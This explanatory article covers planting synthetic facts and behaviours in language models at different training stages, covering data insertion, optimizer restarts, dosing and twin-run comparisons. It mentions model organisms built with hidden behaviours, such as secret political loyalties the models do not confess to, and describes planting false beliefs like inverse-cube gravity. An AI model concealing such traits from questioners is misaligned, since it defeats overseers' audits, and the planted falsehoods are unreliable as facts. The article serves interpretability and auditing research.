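# Inserting synthetic facts and behaviours into language models during pretraining instead of afterwards

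## What does it mean to insert synthetic content during pretraining, and why do it?

Inserting synthetic content during pretraining means adding invented text to the data used for a language model's initial training. The text might describe a fictional government of Mars, or a habit that researchers want the finished model to have. Because the researchers wrote the text, or had another model write it, they know its wording, how often it occurs and when it appeared in training. They can then check whether their tools for looking inside models detect the planted content. Most researchers who plant content for this purpose do it by training a finished chatbot a little further. A smaller group does it earlier, which takes more work but may give a more realistic test.

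### The stages of a training run

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

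$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is large when the model gave low probability to what came next. Nothing in this formula separates a true sentence from a false one, or a real document from one that a researcher made up. A model that has to predict many documents about a fictional event lowers its loss by storing something about that event, and insertion depends on this.

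The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, are the usual example and test bed because Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained in six stages.

| Stage | Data in OLMo 3 | What training does |
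|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Lowers the next-token loss |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code, question answering and instructions | Lowers the next-token loss |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model), with many long documents | Lowers the next-token loss |
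| Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning, SFT) | Prompts with example answers | Raises the probability of the example answers |
| Preference training (direct preference optimization, DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Raises the better answer relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts for which a program or another model can score the answer | Raises the probability of answers that score well |

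The stages up to long-context extension produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The remaining stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Midtraining uses less than 2 percent as many tokens as pretraining, and it overlaps slightly with the neighbouring stages, since the OLMo 3 midtraining mix already contains some instruction data and worked reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation, for which Ai2 added its specialised data during the last part of pretraining itself.

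Throughout a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The weights are enough to use the model but not to resume its training exactly. The optimizer, the routine that turns each batch of text into a small change of the weights, keeps running averages of earlier changes, so a batch keeps contributing to weight changes for some time after the model has processed it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, estimate that about $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of this contribution remains after fifty steps. If a researcher restarts without this optimizer state, the first steps differ from those the original run would have taken. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also has to match. In the 7B OLMo 3 run it climbs for 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of its peak,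 so a document that arrives late generally changes the weights less than it would have near the peak.

Few developers publish all of this. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no public base model, and most open-weight releases come without the training data. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, includes OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus because their data are public and their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training.

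### Planted content as ground truth

Interpretability research examines a model's weights and internal activity to find out what the model has learned, including things it would not reveal in conversation. If a tool indicates that an ordinary model believes some claim or has some hidden preference, nobody can look up whether that is right. Open training data are of limited help, because a sentence among six trillion tokens may have left no trace in the model, and the model may have inferred a fact that no sentence in the corpus states.

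Planting the content supplies the missing answer, or ground truth. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained trait a model organism, after biology's term for a species, such as the mouse, that stands in for others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the model does not confess to when asked directly. An investigator who has not been told the behaviour uses a tool on the model to guess what it is, and the guess is scored against the known behaviour.

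The main way to plant a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They write a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true and draw a list of key facts from it. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that would naturally mention it, plans particular documents, writes them and revises them. The researchers then train the target model on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss, as if they were more pretraining data. In their best-known example, the documents presuppose bad baking advice: an oven at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, and frozen butter in the batter. They used 40,000 documents for most experiments. The number is large because language models are slow to learn from single statements. *Synthetic continued pretraining*,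 a paper on teaching models the contents of a small specialist library, reports that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact.

After inserting the content, the researcher knows the training data but not the mechanism the model built from it, and behaviour is a poor guide to that mechanism. When Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely, it picked the real one. Whether such a model "believes" in cubic gravity depends on the test, and the documents do not settle it. Two model organisms with the same trait can also differ in other respects. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two cake-baking models that show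 the planted behaviour equally often, in about 71 percent of cases, but one chats normally while the other starts repeating itself.

Planted content can show whether a tool recovered the trait, but not whether the tool correctly described the trait's inner workings. It also provides no direct evidence about traits that nobody planted. Applying the tool's score to ordinary models assumes that the test model represents the planted trait in roughly the same way as things it learned in normal training. How plausible this is depends partly on when in training the trait was inserted.

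### Where in the run the content can go

In order, from the earliest point to the latest:

1. Researchers can mix the documents into the corpus from the first token and train a new model. The content then goes through everything that an ordinary fact goes through. Each experiment needs a pretraining run of its own, so this suits small models; Ai2 offers a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining mix for work on a smaller budget.
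2. They can load an intermediate checkpoint, restore the optimizer state and carry on with the original run, except for some altered text. Chang and colleagues did this with OLMo checkpoints that had seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Every hundred steps they replaced part of a batch with passages about invented entities, among them the fortieth government of Mars, and afterwards let pretraining continue as normal.
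3. They can add the documents in midtraining, or train the base model on them just before post-training begins. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, insert documents that discuss the principles a model should follow, and only then train it to behave accordingly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the same order in its own alignment work: synthetic documents on the base model, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
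4. They can alter the data of a post-training stage. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, repeated the preference-training stage of a small OLMo 2 model with part of its data changed, so that the original answers now leaned, for example, towards Italian food. Their aim was to approximate what the developers' data would have looked like if it had carried the trait all along.
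5. They can wait until post-training is over and fine-tune the finished assistant, on synthetic documents or on sample conversations. This is post-hoc insertion, and Szablewski and colleagues describe it as the standard way to make a model organism.

The same documents and loss can be used at several of these points. For example, Wang and colleagues' cake-baking corpus would work as well in midtraining as after post-training. These points differ in what the model has already learned, how much other text surrounds the documents, and how much training follows.

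### Why most researchers insert last

Inserting content after pretraining takes little data and compute. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a recipe from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The recipe uses about 9,600 documents totalling 20.5 million tokens, roughly a five-thousandth of OLMo 3's midtraining mix. It trains the model with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

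The shortcut is also quick to evaluate. Someone who changes a midtraining corpus has to post-train the model again before seeing how the assistant behaves, so testing ten versions of a document set means post-training ten times. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) names this need to repeat post-training as the reason researchers take the shortcut. For the 32B OLMo 3 model, midtraining took about a day and a half and post-training about nine days, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

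Sometimes researchers can only insert synthetic documents after post-training. Apollo works mainly with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for which no base model is available. Even when a base model is available, the developer's post-training recipe is often secret, and an outsider who post-trains the base model with public data gets a different assistant from the official one. In the discussion under Apollo's post, its author concedes that training on documents after post-training is "definitely not ideal". Another researcher there describes inserting them earlier in Nemotron 3 120B, an open Nvidia model, after general midtraining but before supervised fine-tuning. That model acted on the planted knowledge and kept the capabilities of a version without it, but this approach took more effort and compute and gave slower feedback.

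Oliver Daniels-Koch has asked why more papers don't train the base model further on synthetic documents mixed into ordinary pretraining text, which seems more natural than fine-tuning a finished model. He suspected some combination of two explanations: fine-tuning is easier, or people have tried both and found little difference. If convenience is the whole explanation, the field has settled on a method without comparing it with the obvious alternative. Fully open models let outsiders make this comparison. In its release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 invites them to swap in their own data during midtraining or to build on an earlier checkpoint.

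A fact learned in pretraining may be stored differently from one added by narrow fine-tuning. In pretraining, the fact appears in scattered sentences surrounded by text about other things (a single batch for the 7B OLMo 3 holds about four million tokens), and training then continues for a long time, mostly without it. Whatever the weights retain of the fact has to coexist with everything else they encode. In a narrow fine-tuning run, nearly every batch is about the same subject, so the easiest way to lower the loss may be to shift the model towards that subject in every context. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, point out that the loss in narrow training doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so it does little to stop that behaviour from drifting. A tool that finds a trait planted this way might be detecting the shift, and might miss a similar trait that a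 model had acquired through ordinary training.

There are already signs of problems with late insertion. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one in its title. Nutter and colleagues report another, reality drift, in which the model starts to believe in invented entities that the documents never mention. However, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Believe It or Not* that SDF often, though not always, produces genuine belief, so late insertion is not necessarily shallow. Timing may not be the main cause of the problems, because the density of the synthetic documents can vary separately. A researcher can dilute a post-hoc run with unrelated text, and documents packed densely into midtraining could still leave an unusual mark.

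One question is therefore whether a model stores content inserted before post-training in a form closer to its ordinary knowledge than content inserted later. A separate question is how much compute earlier insertion takes and how much control over the finished model's knowledge and behaviour is lost.

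## How is content inserted into a training run?

Inserting content before post-training takes more preparation than fine-tuning a finished model, because the planted text has to fit into an existing stream of data. Researchers write the documents, remove matching text from the surrounding corpus, choose when in the run to insert the documents, and decide how often to repeat them.

### Writing the documents

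Invented people and events are the simplest content to plant, since the model has no earlier knowledge of them to overcome. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a set of models with up to 8 billion weights to study memorisation, and the text they inserted includes biographies of invented people. A script draws a nationality and an occupation from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, picks a name, birthplace and university to suit the nationality, and adds a random birth date, email address and identification number. Nobody can guess a random identification number, so a model that reproduces it must have learned it from the inserted biography.

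Documents that contradict a real fact compete with true statements elsewhere in the corpus, and how hard this makes insertion depends partly on how plausible the claim is. The false facts in *Believe It or Not* vary in plausibility, and Anthropic lists the inverse cube law of gravity among the egregiously false ones. A researcher who plants such a claim also needs to know how often a model trained without the planted documents gives the false answer, because the rate may not be zero.

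A third kind of document describes a behaviour. It may explain what a model does and why without including a conversation in which the model does it. Li and colleagues used documents of this kind, about guiding principles, in midtraining. The test for these documents is the expression rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behaviour on prompts meant to bring it out.

Templates like the one for Hubble's biographies give exact control over each fact but produce text unlike most of the web. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, wanted documents that could pass for ordinary web pages while describing events that never happened. They avoided science fiction, which they considered a weakness of the documents that Chang and colleagues had used. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote everything, in four stages:

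1. It wrote seed events, each a short premise. The prompt supplied some unusual words and a year to work in, so that the events would differ from one another.
2. It expanded each premise into a "fictsheet", an outline that lists the people, places and other details involved.
3. From each fictsheet it wrote documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post.
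4. From each document it wrote questions with short answers. One asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the answer is Thomas Bright.

A question is useful only if answering it requires the document, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt every question twice, once with the source document and once without it. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

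The dataset also includes several ways of holding documents back from training. Withholding one document of each style per event tests whether the model can predict new text about an event it has trained on. Withholding a whole style, such as news, tests whether the knowledge carries over to another kind of writing. Withholding a third of the events altogether checks the questions, because training should not help a model answer questions about events it has never seen.

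Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, did not pass this check cleanly. After training on two thirds of the events, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent. On questions about the withheld events, it rose almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 percent. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the individual facts, such as patterns in the kind of answer the dataset favours. Poor wrong options probably contributed, since many were easy to rule out and the phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions. A researcher who plants facts and reports only that scores on questions about them went up may be measuring the same effect. Withholding whole events reveals this effect, and is easy to do while writing the documents but impossible after training on all of them.

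### Removing matching text from the corpus

If a researcher wants the model to see a passage exactly once, the rest of the corpus must not contain copies of it. This is unlikely to be a problem for random identification numbers, but it is for book passages and benchmark questions, which Wei and colleagues also inserted. They took some passages from Wikipedia articles written after their web corpus's cutoff date, so the corpus was unlikely to contain copies already, and they searched it for copies of the rest.

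Wei and colleagues searched the whole training corpus using an index that quickly finds exact matches. For an insertion of 11 to 40 tokens, they looked for the complete text. For a longer one of $n$ tokens, they looked for stretches of $n/2$ tokens, starting a new stretch every $n/4$ tokens. A 200-token passage yields three overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, and a web page that quotes at least 150 consecutive tokens of it is certain to match one. The search could miss shorter quotations. They then deleted the 7,540 matching web documents, less than 0.002 percent of the corpus. Test questions are often so short that this rule would have removed many harmless pages, so they instead dropped any question that already appeared in the corpus.

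Exact matching does not find paraphrases. It also leaves in place the true statements that a planted falsehood contradicts, but a researcher would usually want to keep those, because an ordinary corpus contains them and removing them would make the falsehood easier to learn. If the researcher starts from an existing checkpoint, the model has already trained on most of the corpus, so deleting documents affects only the remaining data. If the developer has published the earlier data, the researcher can still search it to find which planned insertions to drop.

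### Choosing a checkpoint and resuming the run

Researchers who train from scratch, as Wei and colleagues did, can skip this step. Others need a checkpoint, the data that would have come next and the original training code. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data mixes for pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension, along with the training code, OLMo-core. Ai2 explains in its model card how to find the intermediate checkpoints, whose names give the stage and step. For example, "stage1-step10000" is the model after 10,000 steps of pretraining. Names beginning with "stage2" belong to midtraining, and those beginning with "stage3" belong to long-context extension. Hugging Face explains in its documentation for the Transformers library that users can load a checkpoint by giving its name as the "revision".

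Continuing the original run requires the optimizer state as well as these weights. Most large language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ (the direction and steepness of the loss with respect to that weight), the averages and the resulting change of the weight $\theta$ are

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

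where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for averages that started at zero. The division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ scales each weight's step by how large its gradients have recently been.

If the researcher restarts with empty averages, at the first step $\hat m_t = g_t$ and $\hat v_t = g_t^2$. The fraction is close to plus or minus one, so every weight moves by about the full learning rate, even if that one batch gives little evidence for the change. The disturbance fades as the averages fill up. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value used for Hubble, gradients from before the restart would make up less than 1 percent of $v_t$ after 90 steps even if the researcher had kept the old averages. A run of several thousand steps has time to recover, but a 100-step experiment takes place almost entirely during the disturbance.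 Many researchers reduce the disturbance with a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually from near zero.

If the learning rate is higher than it would have been at that point in the original run, it exaggerates the effect of the inserted documents and of all the other data. If the researcher uses a new schedule that decays the learning rate to zero within a short run, documents near the end have much less effect than those in the middle. A comparison run with the same restart shares these distortions, so researchers can still estimate the documents' effect by comparing the two runs. It is harder to claim that the model learned from the documents as it would have during its original training. Nobody seems to have isolated how much an optimizer reset alone changes what a model learns from planted text.

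Learning-rate schedules can also cause problems for researchers who train from scratch. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with ten experiments inserted into its data, using the same initial weights and batch order as Ai2. They had enough compute for 210 billion tokens, but Ai2 had planned its learning rate for about 4 trillion. If they had simply stopped partway through Ai2's schedule, the learning rate would hardly have begun to fall. They instead followed the schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000. For a fair comparison, they also finished training Ai2's own checkpoint from step 90,000 in the same way, without the experiments.

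A resumed run must also pick up the data where the original left off, or it will repeat some documents and miss others. In the OLMo data pipeline for MaxText, an open-source training library, the choice of text at each step depends only on a random seed, the step number and which part of the data a machine is handling. According to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the program reads the step number from the latest checkpoint and moves the data stream to the matching place. Because those three inputs determine the text at each step, researchers can also work out in advance which documents will surround an insertion.

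### Splicing the text in

Before training, developers join documents end to end, with an end-of-text marker after each one, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. A sequence can contain the end of one web page, several complete pages and the start of another. In Hubble, each sequence has 2,048 tokens and each batch has 1,024 sequences.

Wei and colleagues insert a text by choosing a random sequence and then one of the gaps between its documents. They place the text in that gap with end-of-text markers around it, so that its boundaries look like those of any other document. They then trim the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the inserted text. If they didn't trim it, the extra tokens would push later text along, every subsequent sequence would differ from its counterpart in the run without insertions, and comparing the two runs would no longer isolate the effect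 of the inserted text.

Hubble's inserted texts appear in the training data much as ordinary documents do, except that they never run over from one sequence into the next, as ordinary documents often do, and no sequence contains more than one inserted text. Neither difference seems likely to matter much for texts that average about 98 tokens.

Another method is to overwrite part of a batch at chosen steps, as Chang and colleagues did every hundred steps. Because researchers know exactly when the model trains on the text, they can easily measure its knowledge just before and just after. Random placement better imitates how facts recur in a natural corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk used both methods. They scattered most of their material evenly over the run, replacing the original tokens, but in at least one case they replaced a complete batch. With either method, replacing text instead of adding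 it keeps the number of steps and the learning rate at each step unchanged, though the model loses a small amount of ordinary text.

### Software for insertion

Bordt and Pawelczyk released their code as Pretrain Experiments, a package for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The user writes one settings file that specifies the checkpoint, the texts to insert, the number of training steps and the tests to run. According to the package's *Concepts*, the program then loads the checkpoint, assigns each inserted text a position in the token stream, trains the model and tests it. It leaves the data files unchanged and replaces the original tokens with the inserted ones as the training code reads them. Ai2's own training code doesn't support this replacement, so users install modified versions of it.

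Pretrain Experiments' *Data Insertion* describes three ways of choosing where to insert text. By default, the program picks random positions across the whole run and adds end-of-text markers. It can also pick positions within a range, such as the first 50 million tokens, or use exact positions supplied by the user. With exact positions, it adds markers only if asked. Insertions never overlap, but a random position can fall inside a document, so an inserted text may interrupt a web page. Hubble's method avoids this. The settings file also fixes a random seed for the placement, as Pretrain Experiments' *Configuration Reference* explains, and anyone who reuses the seed gets the same positions.

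The example in Pretrain Experiments' *Quickstart* resumes midtraining of the 7B OLMo 3 model at step 10,000. It inserts each question from ARC-Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren, four times with its answer, trains for 100 steps, and measures how much the model's score on the test has risen. Replacing the question file with a file of synthetic documents would turn this into an experiment on planted facts.

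TokenSmith, by Khan, Godbole and colleagues, grew out of the scripts behind Hubble. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes it as a toolkit for editing, searching and inspecting training data in the format of Megatron, an Nvidia training framework that several others build on. It edits the tokenised files themselves, so a mistake stays in the data until someone notices it. TokenSmith's *Dataset Editing Tutorial* therefore recommends a dry run, which prints the chosen sequence before and after the insertion without saving anything. The printout is worth reading because the automatic checks are not fully reliable. In the tutorial's own output, the function that validates locations rejects sequence 50 even though the dataset has 1,600 sequences.

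### Setting the dose

A dose has several parts: how many different texts the researcher inserts, how often each one recurs, how far apart the repetitions lie and what share of all training tokens they take up. These are not independent. If the inserted texts contain $D$ tokens without repetitions, and the model trains on $N$ tokens of which a share $s$ is inserted, each text occurs on average

$$r = \frac{sN}{D}$$

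times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fixed $s$ at 5 percent of the samples in each batch, so their smaller sets of documents came round more often than the larger ones. They had also tried 50 and 100 percent. At those rates the models learned to recite the documents without showing any period in which they could use the facts more generally.

Wei and colleagues set $r$ directly by randomly assigning each text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They assigned fewer texts to the higher counts, so for every text with 256 copies there are about ten with one copy and 28 with none. The texts with no copies show how well the model does on similar material that was never in its data. Random assignment matters because texts that recur often on the real web also tend to differ in other ways, such as being simpler or more famous. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 steps in the 100-billion-token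 run, which takes 48,000 steps, and about once every 930 steps in the 500-billion-token run.

The insertions in Hubble total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 sequences. They make up 0.08 percent of the tokens in the shorter run but appear in 1.67 percent of the sequences, or about 17 per batch. Wei and colleagues kept the share low partly because Hernandez and colleagues had found that repeated text can noticeably damage a model once it exceeds about 3 percent of the data.

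Researchers can also adjust how often content is inserted according to how well the model is learning it. In one of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted facts about invented entities and measured every 1,000 steps how probable the model found the correct completions. If the probability was below a planned curve, the program inserted the facts more often over the next steps, and if it was above, less often. At the end of training, the probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of factual questions about the entities correctly. This is a practical way to make sure the model knows the content by the end of a long run. It is less suitable for studying how the number of repetitions affects learning, because the researcher no longer chooses that number.

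| Run | Training tokens | Inserted tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, shorter run | 100 billion | 79.9 million | 0.08% |
| Hubble, longer run | 500 billion | 79.9 million | 0.016% |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, invented facts only | 210 billion | 26 million | 0.012% |
| OLMo 3 7B with planted beliefs | 160 million, twice | 7.8 million, twice | 4.9% |

Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments together changed 1.8 percent of the data, but that figure includes 1.5 billion tokens of ordinary web text that they swapped for other ordinary web text.

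### When continued pretraining is much denser than pretraining

A Hugging Face user, siddharthmb, made the last model in the table to test methods that trace a model's output back to particular training documents. According to a copy of its model card at FriendliAI, the developer trained the 7B OLMo 3 base model on a mix of about 160 million tokens. Around 95 percent was ordinary text from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus. The rest was 8,000 synthetic documents for each of two false beliefs, taken from the data released with *Believe It or Not*, and 1,500 paraphrases of questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. One belief is that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees, and the other is an invented piece of Antarctic geology. The base model gave the false answers 5 percent of the time. After training, the rates were 65 percent for one belief and 82.5 percent for the other.

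This is continued pretraining by the definitions used here, since it applies the next-token loss to a base model and mostly to text from the original corpus. But the inserted share is 4.9 percent, about 60 times Hubble's 0.08 percent. The gap is far larger for a single fact. Hubble spreads its insertions over many unrelated texts, and even the most repeated of them occurs only once in about 390 million tokens. In the run that planted false beliefs, a document about each belief appeared every 20,000 tokens, roughly 20,000 times as often. One batch of 512,000 tokens therefore contained about 25 documents on how to bake a cake, for example.

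This concentration on a few claims seems to have mattered more than the overall share. The GSM8K paraphrases were part of the same 4.9 percent, but the model was trained on each question only six times (three paraphrases in each of two passes through the data), and its test score did not improve.

Other features of the run also resemble fine-tuning. It lasted roughly 625 steps on a new learning-rate schedule, with 50 steps of warm-up. The planted documents were still in the mix when it ended, so the run did not test whether the beliefs would survive later training without them. The run is more accurately described as a diluted form of synthetic document fine-tuning, applied to a base model, though it was about 20 times less dense than a run on synthetic documents alone. Calling it "pretraining" without qualification would suggest that the model acquired the beliefs in the way it acquires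 a fact that appears occasionally among trillions of tokens.

The developer would have needed about 10 billion tokens of training, a tenth of OLMo 3's midtraining, to bring the same 7.8 million tokens down to Hubble's share. In the whole of midtraining, they would make up 0.008 percent. Belief rates were high at 4.9 percent, but the beliefs might not take hold at 0.008 percent, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether documents like theirs would have any observable effect at 0.0005 percent. Bordt and Pawelczyk's result is some reason for optimism, since the model learned a good part of their invented facts from only 0.012 percent of the data. However, those facts had no true version elsewhere in the corpus to contradict them, whereas the claim about baking temperatures does.

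## How do twin runs show what the inserted documents caused?

When a model correctly answers a question about a planted fact, it may have learned the answer from the planted documents or guessed it from other text in its corpus. Twin runs are two training runs that are alike except that only one includes the planted documents. Comparing the finished models shows how much of the behaviour would have appeared without them.

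### The effect of the documents

Let $Y$ be any number that a researcher can measure on the finished model, such as the log probability of the planted answer. Let $\omega$ stand for everything about the run other than the documents, including the random initial weights and the order of the data. The effect of the documents is

$$\tau(\omega) = Y^{\text{with}}(\omega) - Y^{\text{without}}(\omega)$$

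Researchers usually want the average of $\tau(\omega)$ over many possible values of $\omega$, because an effect that appears only with one set of initial weights is weak evidence about training in general.

What $\tau$ measures depends on how the documents are inserted. If they replace ordinary text, the control run trains on the text they replaced, so $\tau$ is the effect of the documents compared with that text. Losing that text hardly matters at Hubble's 0.08 percent, but it might at 5 percent. If the documents are added to the ordinary text instead, the run that includes them trains for longer, so $\tau$ combines the effect of their content with the effect of extra training.

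The twins also need the same learning-rate schedule, initial weights and data order. Matching only the weights or only the order removes little of the random variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

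Twin runs can resume from the same checkpoint, with the same optimizer state, instead of starting from scratch. They share their whole history up to that point, and the researcher only has to run the training after it.

### Why one pair is not enough

Two runs can match in all these respects and still end up different. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a stretch of OLMo 2 pretraining from the same checkpoint, with the same batches in the same order, and got different results each time. They attribute this to noise from training across several GPUs. Such differences can be small. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, repeats with the same settings and nominal random seed differed by at most 0.0029 in validation loss.

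Benchmark scores are often less stable than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. The differences remained substantial when only the initial weights varied, although one common-sense test, HellaSwag, was relatively stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), however, which covers language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, reports that training was largely stable, with some exceptions.

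A single pair of runs gives one number, $\tau + e_1 - e_0$, where $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the noise in the two runs. Nothing in that number separates the effect from the noise. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

if the effect itself is the same in every pair. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in the two twins. Sharing a seed helps to the extent that it makes $\rho$ large.

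*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how much pairing can help and where it fails. One model of each 3-billion-parameter pair first trained on an artificial bracket language. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score varied by 0.5 points (54.0 to 54.5), but the gain from the extra stage varied by only 0.2 (1.7 to 1.9). On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so someone with a single pair might have reported either harm or benefit.

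Error bars calculated from the number of test questions describe how the score would change with other questions, but not with another training run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study with a 1,000-question test, the error from the choice of questions was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The ratio may be different in pretraining.

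One pair of runs can still be convincing when the control model would almost never show the behaviour, such as reciting one of Hubble's random identification numbers. Repeated pairs matter more when the effect is small or when ordinary models sometimes show the behaviour anyway.

### Hubble's pairs and random copies

Wei and colleagues trained eight core Hubble models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), training length (100 or 500 billion tokens) and corpus (standard or "perturbed", meaning with the insertions). The models form four pairs, each with a standard and a perturbed twin of the same size and training length. Apart from the insertions, the twins are trained on almost the same text in the same order.

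Each pair has a different model size or training length, so there are no repeat runs to show how much scores vary by chance. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the perturbed 1B model scored 5 points lower than its twin after 100 billion tokens (38 against 43 percent) and 4 points higher after 500 billion (45 against 41 percent). The insertions probably caused neither difference. On most other tests the twins were within a point or two of each other, and Wei and colleagues found no overall loss of capability.

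Hubble also provides causal evidence within a single run. Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256, so a difference in the model's scores between texts with 16 copies and texts with none is evidence of the copies' effect. All the texts share the same initial weights, data order and hardware noise, so anything that changes the scores on all of them equally cancels out.

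Together, the twins and the random copies allow four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Perturbed model: texts with 16 copies against texts with none | The effect of the 16 copies, given that all the other insertions are present |
| Perturbed against standard model: texts with 16 copies | The combined effect of those copies and all the other insertions |
| Perturbed against standard model: texts with no copies | Spillover, the effect of the other insertions on a text that was never inserted |
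| Standard model: texts assigned 16 copies against texts assigned none | Chance differences between the groups, since this model saw neither |

The standard model serves as a control. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's loss on a biography can show that the biography was in its training data. They report the probability that a randomly chosen inserted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen one that was not inserted, so 0.5 is chance. For biographies inserted 256 times, the probability was 1.0 in the perturbed 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens and 0.516 in its standard twin. For biographies inserted once, it was 0.538 in the perturbed model and 0.489 in the standard one.

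Spillover did occur in the perturbed models, which assigned higher probability to never-inserted biographies than the standard models did, presumably because they had learned the template. Spillover also lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, another pronoun test, where contamination with some of the questions made the model worse at questions it had not seen.

Without a twin, a comparison within the perturbed models alone would have made the insertions from another test set, ELLie, look much less effective than they were. ELLie checks whether models understand sentences with words left out, and many of its items share the same first sentence. Random assignment gave some of these related items many copies and others none. The zero-copy items were therefore not a valid control, because the perturbed models had seen close relatives of them. Those models answered more than half of the zero-copy items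 correctly, while the standard models scored near zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for studying how the effect depends on the number of copies.

Small groups can differ by chance even when documents are assigned to them at random. To reduce this risk, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, measured how predictable each book excerpt was to a model that had not trained on the books. They then balanced their 12 groups, which ranged from 1 to 128 copies, on that measure. Their twins are two 3-billion-parameter models that differ in their training objective, not in the inserted text. One always predicts text from left to right, while the other also learns to fill gaps.

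### One biography, worked through

One of Hubble's invented people is Dora Sloan, an American competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on 15 May 1968. Her biography also includes a college, an email address and a random identification number. Suppose the random draw assigned her biography 16 copies, and we want to know how much the model learned about her college from them.

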